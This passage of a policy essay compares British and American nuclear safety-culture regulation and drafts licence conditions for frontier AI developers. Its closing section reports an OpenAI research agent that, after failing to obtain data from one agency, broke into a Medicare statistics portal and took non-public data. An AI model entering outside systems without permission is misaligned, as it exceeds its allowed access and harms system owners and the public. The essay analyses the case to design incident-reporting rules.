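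When the company moves up a level, inspectors visit and meet it more often, and ONR usually agrees with it on the improvements needed to return to routine attention. The company's legal duties and ONR's enforcement powers do not change. ONR tracks the main shortfalls as "regulatory issues", of which level 1 is the most serious. For Analytical Services, ONR set milestones and began working closely with the Environment Agency and the company's own assurance team. ONR charges licensees for its work, as its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) explains, so the company probably pays more too.

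### Why Sellafield is a hard case

Sellafield is the largest nuclear complex in Western Europe, with more than 1,000 buildings, according to World Nuclear News' *Sellafield not achieving value for money, says public auditor* (2024). Some of its worst hazards are in four old ponds and silos that hold spent fuel and radioactive waste. Sellafield Ltd is emptying them to store the contents in safer buildings. The company belongs to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), a public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's oldest nuclear sites.

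Revoking the licence would leave the waste where it is, and the government would need to find another organization able to look after it. A direction to stop work is usually the better remedy, but it is hardly more useful at the ponds and silos, because stopping retrievals keeps the waste in ageing buildings for longer. ONR can still stop a particular dangerous job, but closing the site would not make it safe.

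Fines are also a weak threat, because the company would pay them with public money, so ONR has to rely heavily on persuasion, publicity and persistence. A regulator would have more leverage over an AI developer, which earns money from the activity that creates the risk. Stopping a training run would also prevent some of the danger, although the developer would still have to protect the models it had already built.

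Sellafield provides limited evidence about licensing because the regulator cannot realistically withdraw its licence. Improvement there would suggest that close oversight can work even without that threat. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence against licensing a company that could lose its business.

### The record by subject

| Subject | Recent history | Latest reported attention level |
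|---|---|---|
| Safety at three of the four old ponds and silos, and in the stores for plutonium and similar materials | At the highest level in both March 2024 and March 2025, and kept there in 2025/26 | Significantly enhanced |
| Safety across the rest of the site, apart from Analytical Services | No change over the same period | Enhanced |
| Physical security | Returned to routine in the winter of 2024–25 after about two years | Routine |
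| Cyber security | Prosecution and fine in 2024; level lowered after an assessment in November 2025 | Enhanced |
| Organizational learning | Amber ratings in December 2025, then an enforcement letter | Enhanced |

Physical security is the clearest success. The company completed significant upgrades and passed a demanding exercise before ONR lowered its level of regulatory attention. ONR's 2025 report gives two dates for the change, November 2024 and February 2025.

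Improving cyber security took a prosecution as well as closer regulatory attention. In June 2024 Sellafield Ltd pleaded guilty to three offences committed between 2019 and 2023, including failing to adequately protect sensitive nuclear information on its network. In October 2024 a court fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs. ONR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. The fine was less than 0.02% of the more than £2 billion the company spends each year, so the embarrassment of a criminal conviction may have mattered more.

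A year after the fine, the company was still in significantly enhanced attention for cyber security. ONR had set seven outcomes for it to achieve. In November 2025, ONR finished assessing them, judged that the company had made good progress, and lowered the level of attention to enhanced. ONR and the company then agreed on five more outcomes to be achieved over the next two years, which would allow a return to routine attention.

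Safety has improved more slowly. In 2024/25 the company was retrieving waste from all four old ponds and silos for the first time, but ONR saw limited progress towards the steady rate needed to empty them in good time. It blamed technical difficulties, suppliers and unreliable equipment. ONR reported further progress in 2025/26, including the first can of plutonium residue turned into a stable form of waste, but kept the attention levels unchanged.

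### The inspection of near misses

In December 2025 a specialist inspector examined how Sellafield Ltd learned from "high-potential events". These are incidents or near misses that did no serious harm but could have in slightly different circumstances, so they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. ONR had already placed the company's learning under enhanced attention.

ONR's *Sellafield*, the record of this inspection, describes a sample of four events, three involving nuclear or radiological safety and one involving ordinary workplace safety. The inspector selected most of them by searching event records manually. Sellafield Ltd had investigated two of the four, only one of them with a method suited to finding root causes. Neither investigation led to action on company-wide causes.

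The inspector rated the company Amber, meaning that it needed to improve, on two licence conditions:

- **Condition 7, incidents.** The company had no established way of identifying high-potential events in nuclear and radiological safety. Its guidance on grading reports was unworkable, so staff had come to treat departures from it as normal.
- **Condition 17, management systems.** The inspector found no evidence that the company's first line of checks covered its arrangements for learning. A second line did, but it had not targeted the grading and investigation of events, the steps on which everything else depended.

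The inspector also gave an Amber rating under general health and safety law, because the same faults applied to ordinary accidents. Many staff misunderstood what a root cause was, so they didn't notice when an investigation had failed to find one. The inspector praised the team that graded the reports for its skills and its good relationship with the people running the plants. ONR was satisfied that the shortfalls did not materially increase the risk to workers or the public at the time.

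Four events are too few to show how often the company investigates badly. But the missing procedure and the unworkable guidance are faults regardless of which events the inspector chose. Routinely ignoring a rule because nobody could follow it is also a cultural problem, and ONR could prove this one from the company's own records.

In January 2026 ONR sent an enforcement letter requiring improvements, the usual response to such failings under its enforcement guide. A meeting that month covered the company's efforts to learn, including its use of incentives and its records of hazards that staff had spotted (ONR, 2026). ONR stressed that these arrangements should help people learn from nuclear events and should not encourage "superficial compliance". Rewarding workers for each hazard they report, for example, could lead them to report many trivial ones, such as loose floor tiles.

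### People for the silos

Another review, from April 2025 to March 2026, examined whether Sellafield Ltd had the people and processes to empty its two oldest waste silos, the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo and the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo. The company was merging the teams that run them, and ONR thought the merger had already brought benefits.

In ONR's *Sellafield Site*, inspectors rated training, competent staff and operating instructions Green, which means they sought no formal action, but rated condition 36, on organizational capability, Amber. Long-term planning at the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo was less developed than at the other silo and appeared reactive. This made it harder for the company to make sound decisions about the silo and to challenge its wider priorities effectively. It was unclear how the merged unit would eventually work, and plans for its people and skills were not mature enough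 to support safe and effective retrievals.

ONR's *Sellafield Site* (2026), a companion record from the same review, records a Green rating for condition 36, apparently for the Magnox silo. The two ratings show that organizational capability can differ between neighbouring teams in one company, which a single grade for the whole licensee would have hidden.

The Amber rating also shows what condition 36 adds to the conditions on training and competence. The staff at the silo were qualified for their present jobs, but ONR was worried about whether the company knew how many people, with which skills, it would need over years of retrievals. ONR opened a level 3 regulatory issue to make sure the company dealt with this.

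Staffing problems extended beyond the silos. In October 2025 ONR sent Sellafield Ltd an enforcement letter about frequent shortfalls in minimum safe staffing, the number of people who must be available for roles such as emergency response. No single shortfall had caused an immediate safety concern, but together they raised doubts about whether the site could reliably carry out its emergency plan. The company replied in March 2026 that it was still confident in the plan but accepted that it needed to avoid treating shortfalls as normal. It set up a group led by senior managers to oversee improvements.

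ONR was also pressing Sellafield Ltd on its nuclear baseline, the demonstration that it has enough competent staff for safety. ONR and the company agreed on later deadlines for parts of that work. At the same time, the company was reorganizing and running a voluntary exit scheme. The scheme did not necessarily conflict with the need for staff, since a company can have too many people in some jobs and too few in others, but it could remove people before the company had finished working out whom it needed. In March 2026, ONR held a workshop on how the company would protect safety during the changes.

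### The reports of autumn 2026

In the Chief Nuclear Inspector's next annual report, published on 8 October 2026, ONR judged the industry safe and secure overall, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026). ONR was less confident where companies had not yet sufficiently embedded improvements in leadership, governance and specialist skills. It listed industrial safety at Sellafield among the problems that needed "stronger and more sustained delivery".

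In November ONR published its site report for April to September 2026. *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) describes several of the incidents. In September a compressor failed while supplying air to workers in sealed suits. The backup supply failed too, and the workers made an emergency evacuation. In other incidents, lead shielding blocks fell about six metres, and a container of special nuclear material, the category that includes plutonium, was found damaged.

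Shield also mentions a steel crane rope that fell near workers. This is probably the accident of 17 April 2025 that ONR was still investigating a year later, so it should not count as a new failure in the summer of 2026. The other incidents do not show whether the culture had improved or worsened, because better reporting alone can raise the count. A more useful measure would be how many of these incidents the company investigated properly and whether it then fixed the causes, which the December inspection found it had failed to do.

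### Whether closer attention improved the culture

Supporters of this kind of oversight can cite security as an example. Physical security returned to routine regulatory attention in about two years, and cyber security has moved down one level. In both cases, the company had to meet requirements that ONR could set out in advance and then check. For example, an exercise can test whether guards and managers are able to respond to an attack, and ONR can check whether the company has completed an upgrade.

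These successes are weaker evidence for licensing than they first appear. Nuclear security comes under separate regulations and an approved security plan, so the cyber security offences were not breaches of the 36 licence conditions. During the period of closer attention, the company was also upgrading its security, and ONR prosecuted it. In its 2025 report, ONR expected the chief executive and the head of information security to keep driving improvements in cyber security. It is therefore hard to tell how much the company would have improved under routine regulatory attention with the same leaders, money and court case.

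The attention level is also ONR's own judgement. When ONR lowers it, the inspectors who asked for improvements are the ones deciding that the site has made them. That judgement may still be right, and on physical security it rested partly on an exercise, but it is not independent proof that oversight worked. ONR also tends to raise a site's level after a bad period, and some of the recovery that follows might have happened anyway.

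Habits at Sellafield changed more slowly. In the three years to January 2026, ONR gave Amber ratings after four inspections of maintenance in the areas that handle special nuclear materials. These areas were in significantly enhanced attention for much of that time. ONR concluded that the company was carrying out its maintenance arrangements poorly and sent an enforcement letter in February 2026. Elsewhere on the site, the company had wrongly classified some maintenance that mattered to nuclear safety as ordinary work and had not done 25 of the tasks.

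Closer attention may have had little effect on everyday work. The poor ratings may also partly reflect inspectors looking harder and so finding more problems. Most of the inspections in the half-year to March 2026 ended in Green ratings. In one area, workers' knowledge of how to respond to a criticality alarm, which warns of an accidental nuclear chain reaction, had improved since an earlier problem that the company had investigated itself and acted on. Still, the same kind of maintenance failing kept recurring over three years, which is a long time for it to persist.

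A direct test would compare what staff thought before and after the extra attention. Sellafield Ltd ran its first Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory survey only recently. It discussed the results with ONR in March 2026, but one survey can't show a trend. Even a better score next time would be hard to interpret, because the reorganization and voluntary exits will have changed both the jobs and the people who answer.

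Outside reviews have found continuing problems and some improvement. In October 2024 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that Sellafield was not yet achieving value for money, citing concerns about project management, the pace of work and staffing. In June 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned of "intolerable risks", according to The Chemical Engineer's *Sellafield failing to address 'intolerable risks', damning parliamentary report warns*. The committee found that the company had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste from several buildings, and it saw signs of a poor workplace culture. David Peattie, the NDA's chief executive, said the organization took the findings seriously and noted that the committee had recognized improvements in delivering major projects.

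Neither body set out to measure the effect of ONR's attention levels. Missed retrieval targets are also a poor measure of safety culture, since a careful team might miss a target because it stopped to fix a crane. Still, the two inquiries are evidence that years of close oversight had not turned Sellafield into a well-run organization by 2025.

The committee also asked for better information about the health of the organizations in the NDA's group. The NDA responded in October with a report based on staff surveys, workforce data and the group's arrangements for raising concerns (NDA, 2026). The report described its results as a baseline for measuring future progress. This was the state's first published baseline for the group's culture, and it came long after ONR had begun giving Sellafield extra attention.

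ONR can more plausibly claim that closer attention uncovered problems the company had missed. ONR's checks targeted the grading and investigation of incidents, which Sellafield Ltd's own checks had not. ONR also connected staffing shortfalls that had looked tolerable one at a time. Finding a weakness is valuable even if the company takes years to correct it, but an AI regulator should not assume that correction will follow quickly.

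Two other sites moved in opposite directions in 2025/26. Devonport Royal Dockyard, which maintains nuclear submarines, had been in enhanced attention over its leadership, governance and decision-making. ONR closed its most serious regulatory issue there in 2024/25, stepped back to see whether the company could keep improving on its own, and later returned the site to routine attention. Hartlepool, a nuclear power station run by EDF, entered enhanced attention in early 2025 because of concerns about workers' safety, the number of incidents and the quality of its safety cases. EDF and ONR agreed on areas for improvement, but incidents kept increasing, and ONR moved the station to the highest level of attention on 24 March 2026. *Thirty six incidents reported at Hartlepool nuclear power plant since 2025* (Pashby, 2026) found that EDF had rated 35 of the 36 incidents as having no safety significance,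 although some incidents at the station had injured workers. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Enhanced oversight for Hartlepool*, ONR still considered the station safe to operate and said the higher level reflected the extra effort it needed to be confident of that. Devonport suggests that a company can improve its leadership under close attention, and stepping back tested that improvement better than another supervised year would have. At Hartlepool, a year of enhanced attention and an agreed plan did not stop the decline, even though EDF, unlike Sellafield Ltd, ran a plant that earned money only while it was allowed to operate.

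## The American alternative: expecting a safety culture without making it a licence condition

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees with ONR that a weak safety culture can lead to an accident, but it has never made a good culture a legal requirement. It publishes its expectations, looks for signs of trouble in ordinary inspection results, and directly assesses a company's culture only when it has a specific concern, usually because a plant is performing badly.

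### An expectation without legal force

The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and staff commit to putting safety above competing goals. It applies to licensees, licence applicants and suppliers of safety-related parts. It lists nine traits of a good culture: leaders' commitment to safety, prompt correction of problems, personal accountability, careful control of work, continuous learning, freedom to raise concerns, communication about safety, trust and respect, and a questioning attitude.

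The NRC cannot enforce the statement and did not write the traits for use in inspections. It promised that it would "not monitor or trend values" and left that job to the companies. It would watch performance instead, because inspectors can measure it and a decline may point to a problem with the culture.

The NRC said it chose a policy over a rule because a policy would engage the industry more effectively, though it kept the option of a rule open. It left out instructions for carrying out the policy because it regulates hospitals and industrial radiographers as well as reactors, and some would find the policy much harder to carry out than others. That reason would be weaker for frontier AI, where a licence might cover ten fairly similar companies.

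The industry had a large part in the wording. At a workshop in February 2010, panellists representing reactor operators, medical users, industry bodies and the public agreed on a definition of safety culture and a set of traits. The NRC adopted both and added only one trait, a questioning attitude, to guard against complacency.

Two drafts drew 76 comments, many of them in agreement. Other commenters asked for more guidance, credit for work already under way, and clarity about suppliers outside the NRC's jurisdiction. Some asked how the NRC would enforce the policy, and one called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad performance standards. The NRC replied that such critics had misunderstood or disregarded what a policy statement was, which did not really answer them. In *NRC and Safety Culture*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2014) mocked the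 NRC for declaring good cultures "swell" without requiring anyone to have one. That criticism of the statement is fair, but the NRC had already built safety culture into its reactor inspections.

### Davis-Besse and the choice of 2004

It did so because of Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where leaking coolant had eaten through the steel top of the reactor vessel. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, called this the country's most serious commercial nuclear safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. GAO found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leakage and corrosion but did not recognize their importance. At a later U.S. House hearing, one speaker noted that the NRC had been giving the plant green ratings, the best available, while the metal corroded.

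The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, agreed to keep the plant shut until the company had replaced the vessel head and changed the safety culture, and the NRC fined the company more than $5 million, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In March 2004 the NRC also issued an order that modified the plant's licence and required independent assessments of its safety culture. A survey and an assessment in 2005 found deficiencies, and inspectors returned in August 2006 to check whether the company's remedies had worked (NRC, 2006). The NRC can therefore impose binding duties about safety culture on a single company, at least after a serious failure.

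For the rest of the industry, NRC staff gave the five-member Commission 11 options in 2004. According to *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review* (McKenna, 2023), an internal NRC evaluation, the Commission rejected a systematic inspection of culture at every plant. It also told staff not to survey plant employees, the method ONR recommends starting with, and to rely on inspectors' observations and other information the NRC already had. It chose to make more use of "cross-cutting" causes, meaning weaknesses such as poor decision-making that can affect many parts of a plant.

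### One finding, from the pump to the boardroom

The NRC gives each significant inspection finding a colour. Green means very low safety significance, and White, Yellow and Red mean progressively more. The NRC also colours some performance data, such as unplanned shutdowns, and uses both to place each plant in a column of its "action matrix". The NRC's *Information on the Changes Made to the Reactor Oversight Process* (2006) explained to plant owners how the agency would address safety culture at plants in each column.

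| Column | Results that put a plant there | What happens about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Green only | Inspectors tag findings with their causes |
| 2 | White | Inspectors check that the company considered culture as a possible cause |
| 3 | One Yellow | Inspectors decide for themselves whether culture contributed; the NRC may evaluate it or request an independent assessment |
| 4 | Several Yellow or one Red | The company obtains an independent assessment and the NRC carries out its own |

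Suppose an inspector discovers that mechanics ignored the written instructions when they rebuilt an emergency pump, and that the pump would have failed if needed. A second pump was working, so the finding is Green. The company must correct the fault.

The inspector then tags the finding with its main cause. Until 2026 there were 23 tags: 14 for human performance, six for how the plant finds and fixes problems, and three for freedom to raise concerns. If the mechanics were careless, the inspector might choose a tag about following procedures, but a tag about leadership might fit just as well if a supervisor had told them to hurry.

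One tag has no consequences, but the NRC identifies a "theme" when there are six findings with the same tag in 12 months, 20 findings of any kind under human performance, or 12 under finding and fixing problems. If the theme lasts for three assessments in a row, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue" and tells the company it is concerned. Under the 2006 procedure, the NRC could ask the company to assess its own culture if the issue persisted.

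A more dangerous fault would bring closer scrutiny sooner. If the second pump had also been broken, the finding might have been White or Yellow, and inspectors would have examined the company's explanation of the causes.

McKenna's "Licensee 4", identified in the report's references as Grand Gulf in Mississippi, took the slower route. Inspectors recorded concerns about its culture as early as 2016. It then had three White results in the same area of safety within four years but stayed in column 2. In 2015, the NRC had raised the threshold for column 3 from two simultaneous White results to three. The plant entered column 3 only after a Yellow result in 2020. Inspectors then reviewed an outside assessment of its culture and found that the plant was failing to learn from events elsewhere. McKenna's team thought that an earlier assessment might have prevented some of the trouble. Some NRC staff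 and managers disagreed and considered the higher threshold appropriate.

### Whether the tags give useful warning

In 15 years of data, McKenna's team found that tags helped predict decline. Among plants in column 1, 42% of those with at least 14 human-performance tags in a year moved to a worse column the next year, compared with 18% of the others. With a threshold of six tags about finding and fixing problems, the figures were 43% and 17%.

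These differences are large, but most of the heavily tagged plants did not decline. About 80% of Green findings receive a cross-cutting tag, so a plant with many tags usually just has many findings. The figures may therefore show only that small faults precede larger ones, not that inspectors had identified the right cultural cause.

The NRC also found it hard to turn warnings into action. Its *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) counts only two cross-cutting issues in the decade after the NRC raised the thresholds in 2015. The old threshold for a theme would have produced 89 of them. NRC staff concluded that companies were correcting problems without being pushed, while some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high to be useful, and the counts alone don't show which view is right.

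Full assessments have a better record. Since 2006, five plants have had one while in column 4, and as of McKenna's review none had fallen back into column 3 or 4. Two of the five had first entered column 3 around 2008, when inspectors accepted the companies' own analyses without evaluating the culture themselves. Both were back in column 3 in 2010 and had deteriorated further by 2011. Five plants are too few to prove much, and while in column 4 they also received far more of every other kind of inspection. McKenna's team judged the programme highly effective in column 4 but only partially effective in columns 1 and 2, where it was supposed to prevent decline.

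### Character and competence in contested cases

The NRC does judge companies when it licenses them. An applicant must be technically qualified and, in many cases, financially qualified, and the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider the applicant's character. If opponents obtain a hearing before a licensing board, a panel that decides disputed cases, the board can end up judging the company's managers. Opponents can raise the subject again later. In a case about a transfer of operating authority at Georgia Power, the NRC (1993) accepted allegations about management's character and competence as grounds for taking part in it.

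An early test was the South Texas Project, where Houston Lighting & Power was building two reactors with Brown & Root as designer and builder. According to the NRC's *Order to Show Cause*, in 1977 the agency investigated allegations of threats against quality inspectors who found fault with the concrete work. It came to believe that the basic problem was the utility's inadequate control over construction, and that this had caused serious deficiencies in quality assurance.

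An NRC staff memorandum records that on 22 September 1980 the Commission told the licensing board to hold an expedited hearing on the company's "managerial competence and corporate character" and to give an early, separate decision. The board asked whether the company had abdicated responsibility to Brown & Root and failed to keep itself informed. ONR similarly asks whether a licensee is an intelligent customer and the controlling mind of its site. The board also asked whether the company's past record would disqualify it if its later corrections were ignored.

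In its early decision, issued in 1984, the board found no basis for concluding that the company then lacked the competence or character to eventually receive operating licences. The finding was provisional because the board had yet to hear evidence about a consultant's report on Brown & Root's engineering and about the contractors that had replaced Brown & Root. Both reactors received operating licences later in the decade.

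The Three Mile Island case took longer. After the accident at Unit 2, the NRC ordered the undamaged Unit 1 to stay shut, and in August 1979 it set up a board to decide whether the reactor could restart safely. Most of the issues concerned the managerial, financial and technical resources of the owner, General Public Utilities, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local group that opposed the restart.

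The hearings covered operator training and, later, allegations that staff had falsified leak tests at Unit 2. In May 1984 an appeal board sent three issues of competence and integrity back for more hearings (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, 1985). The Commission had said in 1983 that it would not rule on the managers until the relevant parts of a leak-test investigation were complete. Within months its staff were commenting on a conditional restart, and the NRC (1984) had to answer a congressman who asked whether the policy had changed.

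In May 1985 the Commission voted four to one to let the reactor restart after more than six years idle. NRC records show that two management issues were still pending, one about the training programme and the other about a message on the accident that the owner's president had sent to a congressman. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the company had by then replaced many of its officers, and that opponents went to court within minutes of the vote.

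In both cases the company changed while the NRC was judging it. The proceedings may have been useful partly because they put pressure on the companies to replace managers or contractors, although enforcement action and public anger did too. A similar delay would be a serious problem in AI, since a developer could train several generations of models before a board ruled on the managers responsible for the first.

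### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactors, and Congress had already asked it to inspect more efficiently. NRC staff proposed replacing the 23 tags with three, one for each cross-cutting area. The staff considered abolishing the tags but advised against it because problems in these areas had often been the root cause of serious decline.

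The commissioners split three to two on the tags. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, Wright (2025) called the programme "too subjective" but wanted to keep it because, in Wright's view, no other part of reactor oversight gave insight into culture. Wright voted against the simpler tags and asked staff to look for objective ways to evaluate culture. Crowell also voted no in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*. Marzano supported the change in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* but warned against losing the ability to detect decline.

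The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (26 January 2026) approved the three tags and told staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme. It also ended the rule that moved a plant to column 3 after three White results in one area, and stopped counting White findings that a company identifies itself. No plant had reached column 3 by accumulating White results since 2015. Supporters took this as a sign that little would change, while Crowell thought it might mean the rule was working.

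A plant with several White results will now stay in column 2, where inspectors do not have to decide for themselves whether culture contributed. They could still use a separate procedure for following up employees' fears about raising concerns. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* extends that procedure to other traits of culture, as McKenna's team had recommended.

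In March the Commission approved deeper cuts, of about 38% in safety inspection resources and 50% in security inspection, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC justified the safety cuts by citing the industry's improvement, including a roughly 60% fall in events that could have led to an accident. It also changed the test inspectors use to decide which minor faults to write up. Fewer inspection hours and the new test will probably lead to fewer findings, and so fewer tags. An earlier change to the screening process was the main reason Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020.

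The policy statement is still in place, and the NRC can still assess safety culture at the worst-performing plants. The licensing rules may still change. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul that would apply to existing plants and new applicants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

### Britain and America compared

The British design gives the regulator more to enforce, except when employers punish workers for raising safety concerns. A federal rule forbids American nuclear employers from doing this. The plant manager imagined earlier, who moved two objecting engineers to worse jobs, would risk breaking that rule, while ONR would have to rely on the broad duty to give safety due priority. For most other cultural failings, the NRC must find a breach of a more specific requirement or wait until the plant's results justify a closer look.

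American companies can predict the regulator's response more easily, because the NRC publishes what it will do for each colour and column. The NRC intended this when it introduced the system in 2000, because people saw the previous one as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency, according to its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). Yet the tags, the part of the system that deals with culture, brought the subjectivity back. Separately, American limits on vague rules would constrain any licence that used a word like "adequate".

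ONR can also intervene earlier than the NRC, and in more management decisions. It could make the company that wanted to cut its safety department from 90 posts to 60 wait for permission. The NRC's policy statement does not give the NRC this power, although more specific rules protect some posts. If the cut was a mistake, American inspectors might learn of it a year later, after finding several badly maintained pumps.

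Waiting for results is reasonable if small failures come before large ones and somebody notices them. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every reactor site and has 25 years of findings to compare. Before it had built up that record, it missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. A new AI regulator would have neither the inspectors nor the record, so for its first few years it could learn little about a developer's culture by counting findings.

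## Rewriting the nuclear conditions for an AI developer

A new AI regulator would have no record of past findings, so it would need duties it could enforce from the day it granted its first licence. The British nuclear conditions are a natural starting point. The eight draft conditions below are illustrations that nobody has proposed in this form. Like the nuclear conditions, they leave most procedures to the developer. They set fixed deadlines where the developer could do serious damage while arguing with the regulator about what "adequate" meant.

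### Six conditions on running the company

> Controlling mind: The licensee shall name the board and the executive who decide whether it may train a model, use it internally or release it. No parent company, investor or supplier may overrule their decision to stop.

This condition would turn ONR's expectation that a licensee be the controlling mind of its site into a binding duty. Nuclear condition 3 similarly makes the licensee control property deals so that it keeps overall control of the site. For an AI developer, the equivalent of a property deal would be a large investment or a contract for computing power. The likely failure is that the executive approves what a founder or the largest investor has already decided. A regulator could check for this by reading the investment and computing contracts for clauses that let an outsider set a launch date, and by comparing the executive's decisions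 with the messages that came before them.

> Safety baseline: The licensee shall list, justify and maintain the posts, skills, money and computing power it needs to test, monitor and secure its models.

This adapts condition 36 and ONR's guide to the nuclear version, *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline*. The main addition is computing power, because safety researchers can't test a large model without it and product teams want the same chips. Records of which team used which chips would be good evidence, because they are harder to embellish than an organization chart. A company could still fill every safety post and then move the people and chips to product work for a few weeks before each launch, so the regulator should examine those weeks and not rely on annual averages.

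> Reorganization: The licensee shall classify each change to its structure, staff or computing budgets by the harm it could do if poorly planned. It shall give the regulator 20 working days' notice of any change in the higher classes, and shall not make the change while the regulator is reviewing it.

ONR already expects this much notice for the second-highest class of change at a nuclear site. The evidence would be the company's register of changes, checked against its payroll. The duty would also cover changes meant to improve safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that train and run its models to projects such as alignment. The move will probably strengthen its safety work, but somebody should check that the employees who moved can do their new jobs and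 that the teams they left can still catch faults in training. The regulator would need the power to waive the notice period for a helpful change. The condition would most likely fail when a change happens that nobody proposed, such as a rival hiring five members of an eight-person security team.

> The licensee shall refer each plan for a large training run, a new internal use or a release to a safety committee of at least seven people, three of them independent. The licensee shall tell the regulator before acting against the committee's advice.

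Condition 13 requires only one independent member on the committee and gives the licensee 14 days to send ONR the record of a meeting. An AI developer could release a model and sign up millions of users in that time, so the draft requires notice before the developer acts. Condition 13 also lets a licensee get advice on urgent proposals without a full meeting, under a procedure that ONR has approved. AI developers would be tempted to treat every proposal as urgent. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the papers the members received with the test results the developer had at the time. The committee will fail if staff send it a reassuring summary the night before a meeting, or if its independent members hope to work for the developer.

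> The licensee shall employ an independent challenge team that has no stake in launch dates and can examine any model, record or meeting. Managers shall answer the team's letters of concern in writing. The team shall send the regulator any letter still unresolved after ten working days.

The challengers would be modelled on the internal regulator that ONR expects nuclear licensees to have. ONR also wants boards to track actions arising from independent challenge until they are complete, so the board's list of unfinished actions would be useful evidence alongside the letters. A year without letters would be worrying at a company that had released several models. Pay is a problem peculiar to AI companies. Many employees own shares whose value depends on launches, so the company might have to pay its challengers in cash. Product teams might also ask the challengers for help in passing tests,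 which would leave the challengers reviewing their own work.

> **Competent persons.** Only people the licensee has assessed as competent may approve a large training run, a new internal use or a release. The regulator may object to any of them, including the chief executive.

The draft draws on Conditions 12 and 26. Condition 26 forbids any operation that may affect safety unless a qualified and experienced person supervises it. The draft also covers the chief executive, who may well make the final decision on a release. An assessor could test the people who approve releases by giving them a safety report with a planted error. The weak point is that AI has no recognized qualification for this job, so a company could define competence to fit the people it already has.

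### What the leading developers already have

Developers have voluntarily set up bodies that resemble some of these. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight. The table lists the powers the companies had described by the end of 2025, and some may have changed since.

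| Developer | Body or officer | Power | Difference from the draft conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, part of its nonprofit foundation | Can stop a release | No licensing body receives its minutes |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Reviews risks and safeguards; company leaders decide | Consists of insiders |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can choose a majority of the board | Chooses directors but does not approve individual releases |
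| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Shares key safety decisions with the chief executive | Takes part in the decisions a challenger would examine |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | Review the response when a model reaches a warning threshold | Consist of insiders |

OpenAI's committee has more formal power than a nuclear safety committee, which can only advise. As with the hypothetical head of safety discussed earlier, the committee's record would be better evidence of its influence than its written powers. Anthropic's trust could replace directors who ignored safety, but that would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

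Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) lists METR, SecureBio and Accenture among them. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to have such evaluators, who would judge whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.

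Embedded evaluators could do much of the challenge team's work, and they would probably find it easier than employees do to criticize managers. But a company that invites evaluators in can presumably also withdraw their access. A licence could make that access permanent and let the evaluators report directly to the regulator. It could also stop a company from weakening its own committee without notice.

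### Incident reporting and the Medicare breach

> Incidents: The licensee shall take all reasonable steps to detect any case in which a model enters an outside system without permission or evades a safeguard. Within 72 hours of first suspecting one, it shall tell the regulator and the owner of any affected system what it knows.

Among the nuclear conditions, condition 7 is the main source for the reporting duty, but it leaves the deadline to the licensee. The duty to detect comes from condition 34, which requires the licensee to ensure, as far as it reasonably can, that radioactive material cannot leak unnoticed.

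An OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal provides a test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending and had not given it the usual safeguards of a public model. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

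| Stage | What happened | Under the draft condition |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later | OpenAI would have to explain why it could not reasonably have noticed sooner |
| Notice | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, another 29 days later | The regulator and the agency would have known by 15 August |
| Receipt | Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September | The regulator could have alerted the agency through a channel that somebody always watches |

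The Australian prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had planned to give a detailed account after finishing its investigation, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*). Under the wording of condition 7 alone, OpenAI could have argued that finishing the investigation first was an adequate arrangement. A fixed deadline removes that argument and would have saved at least 26 days.

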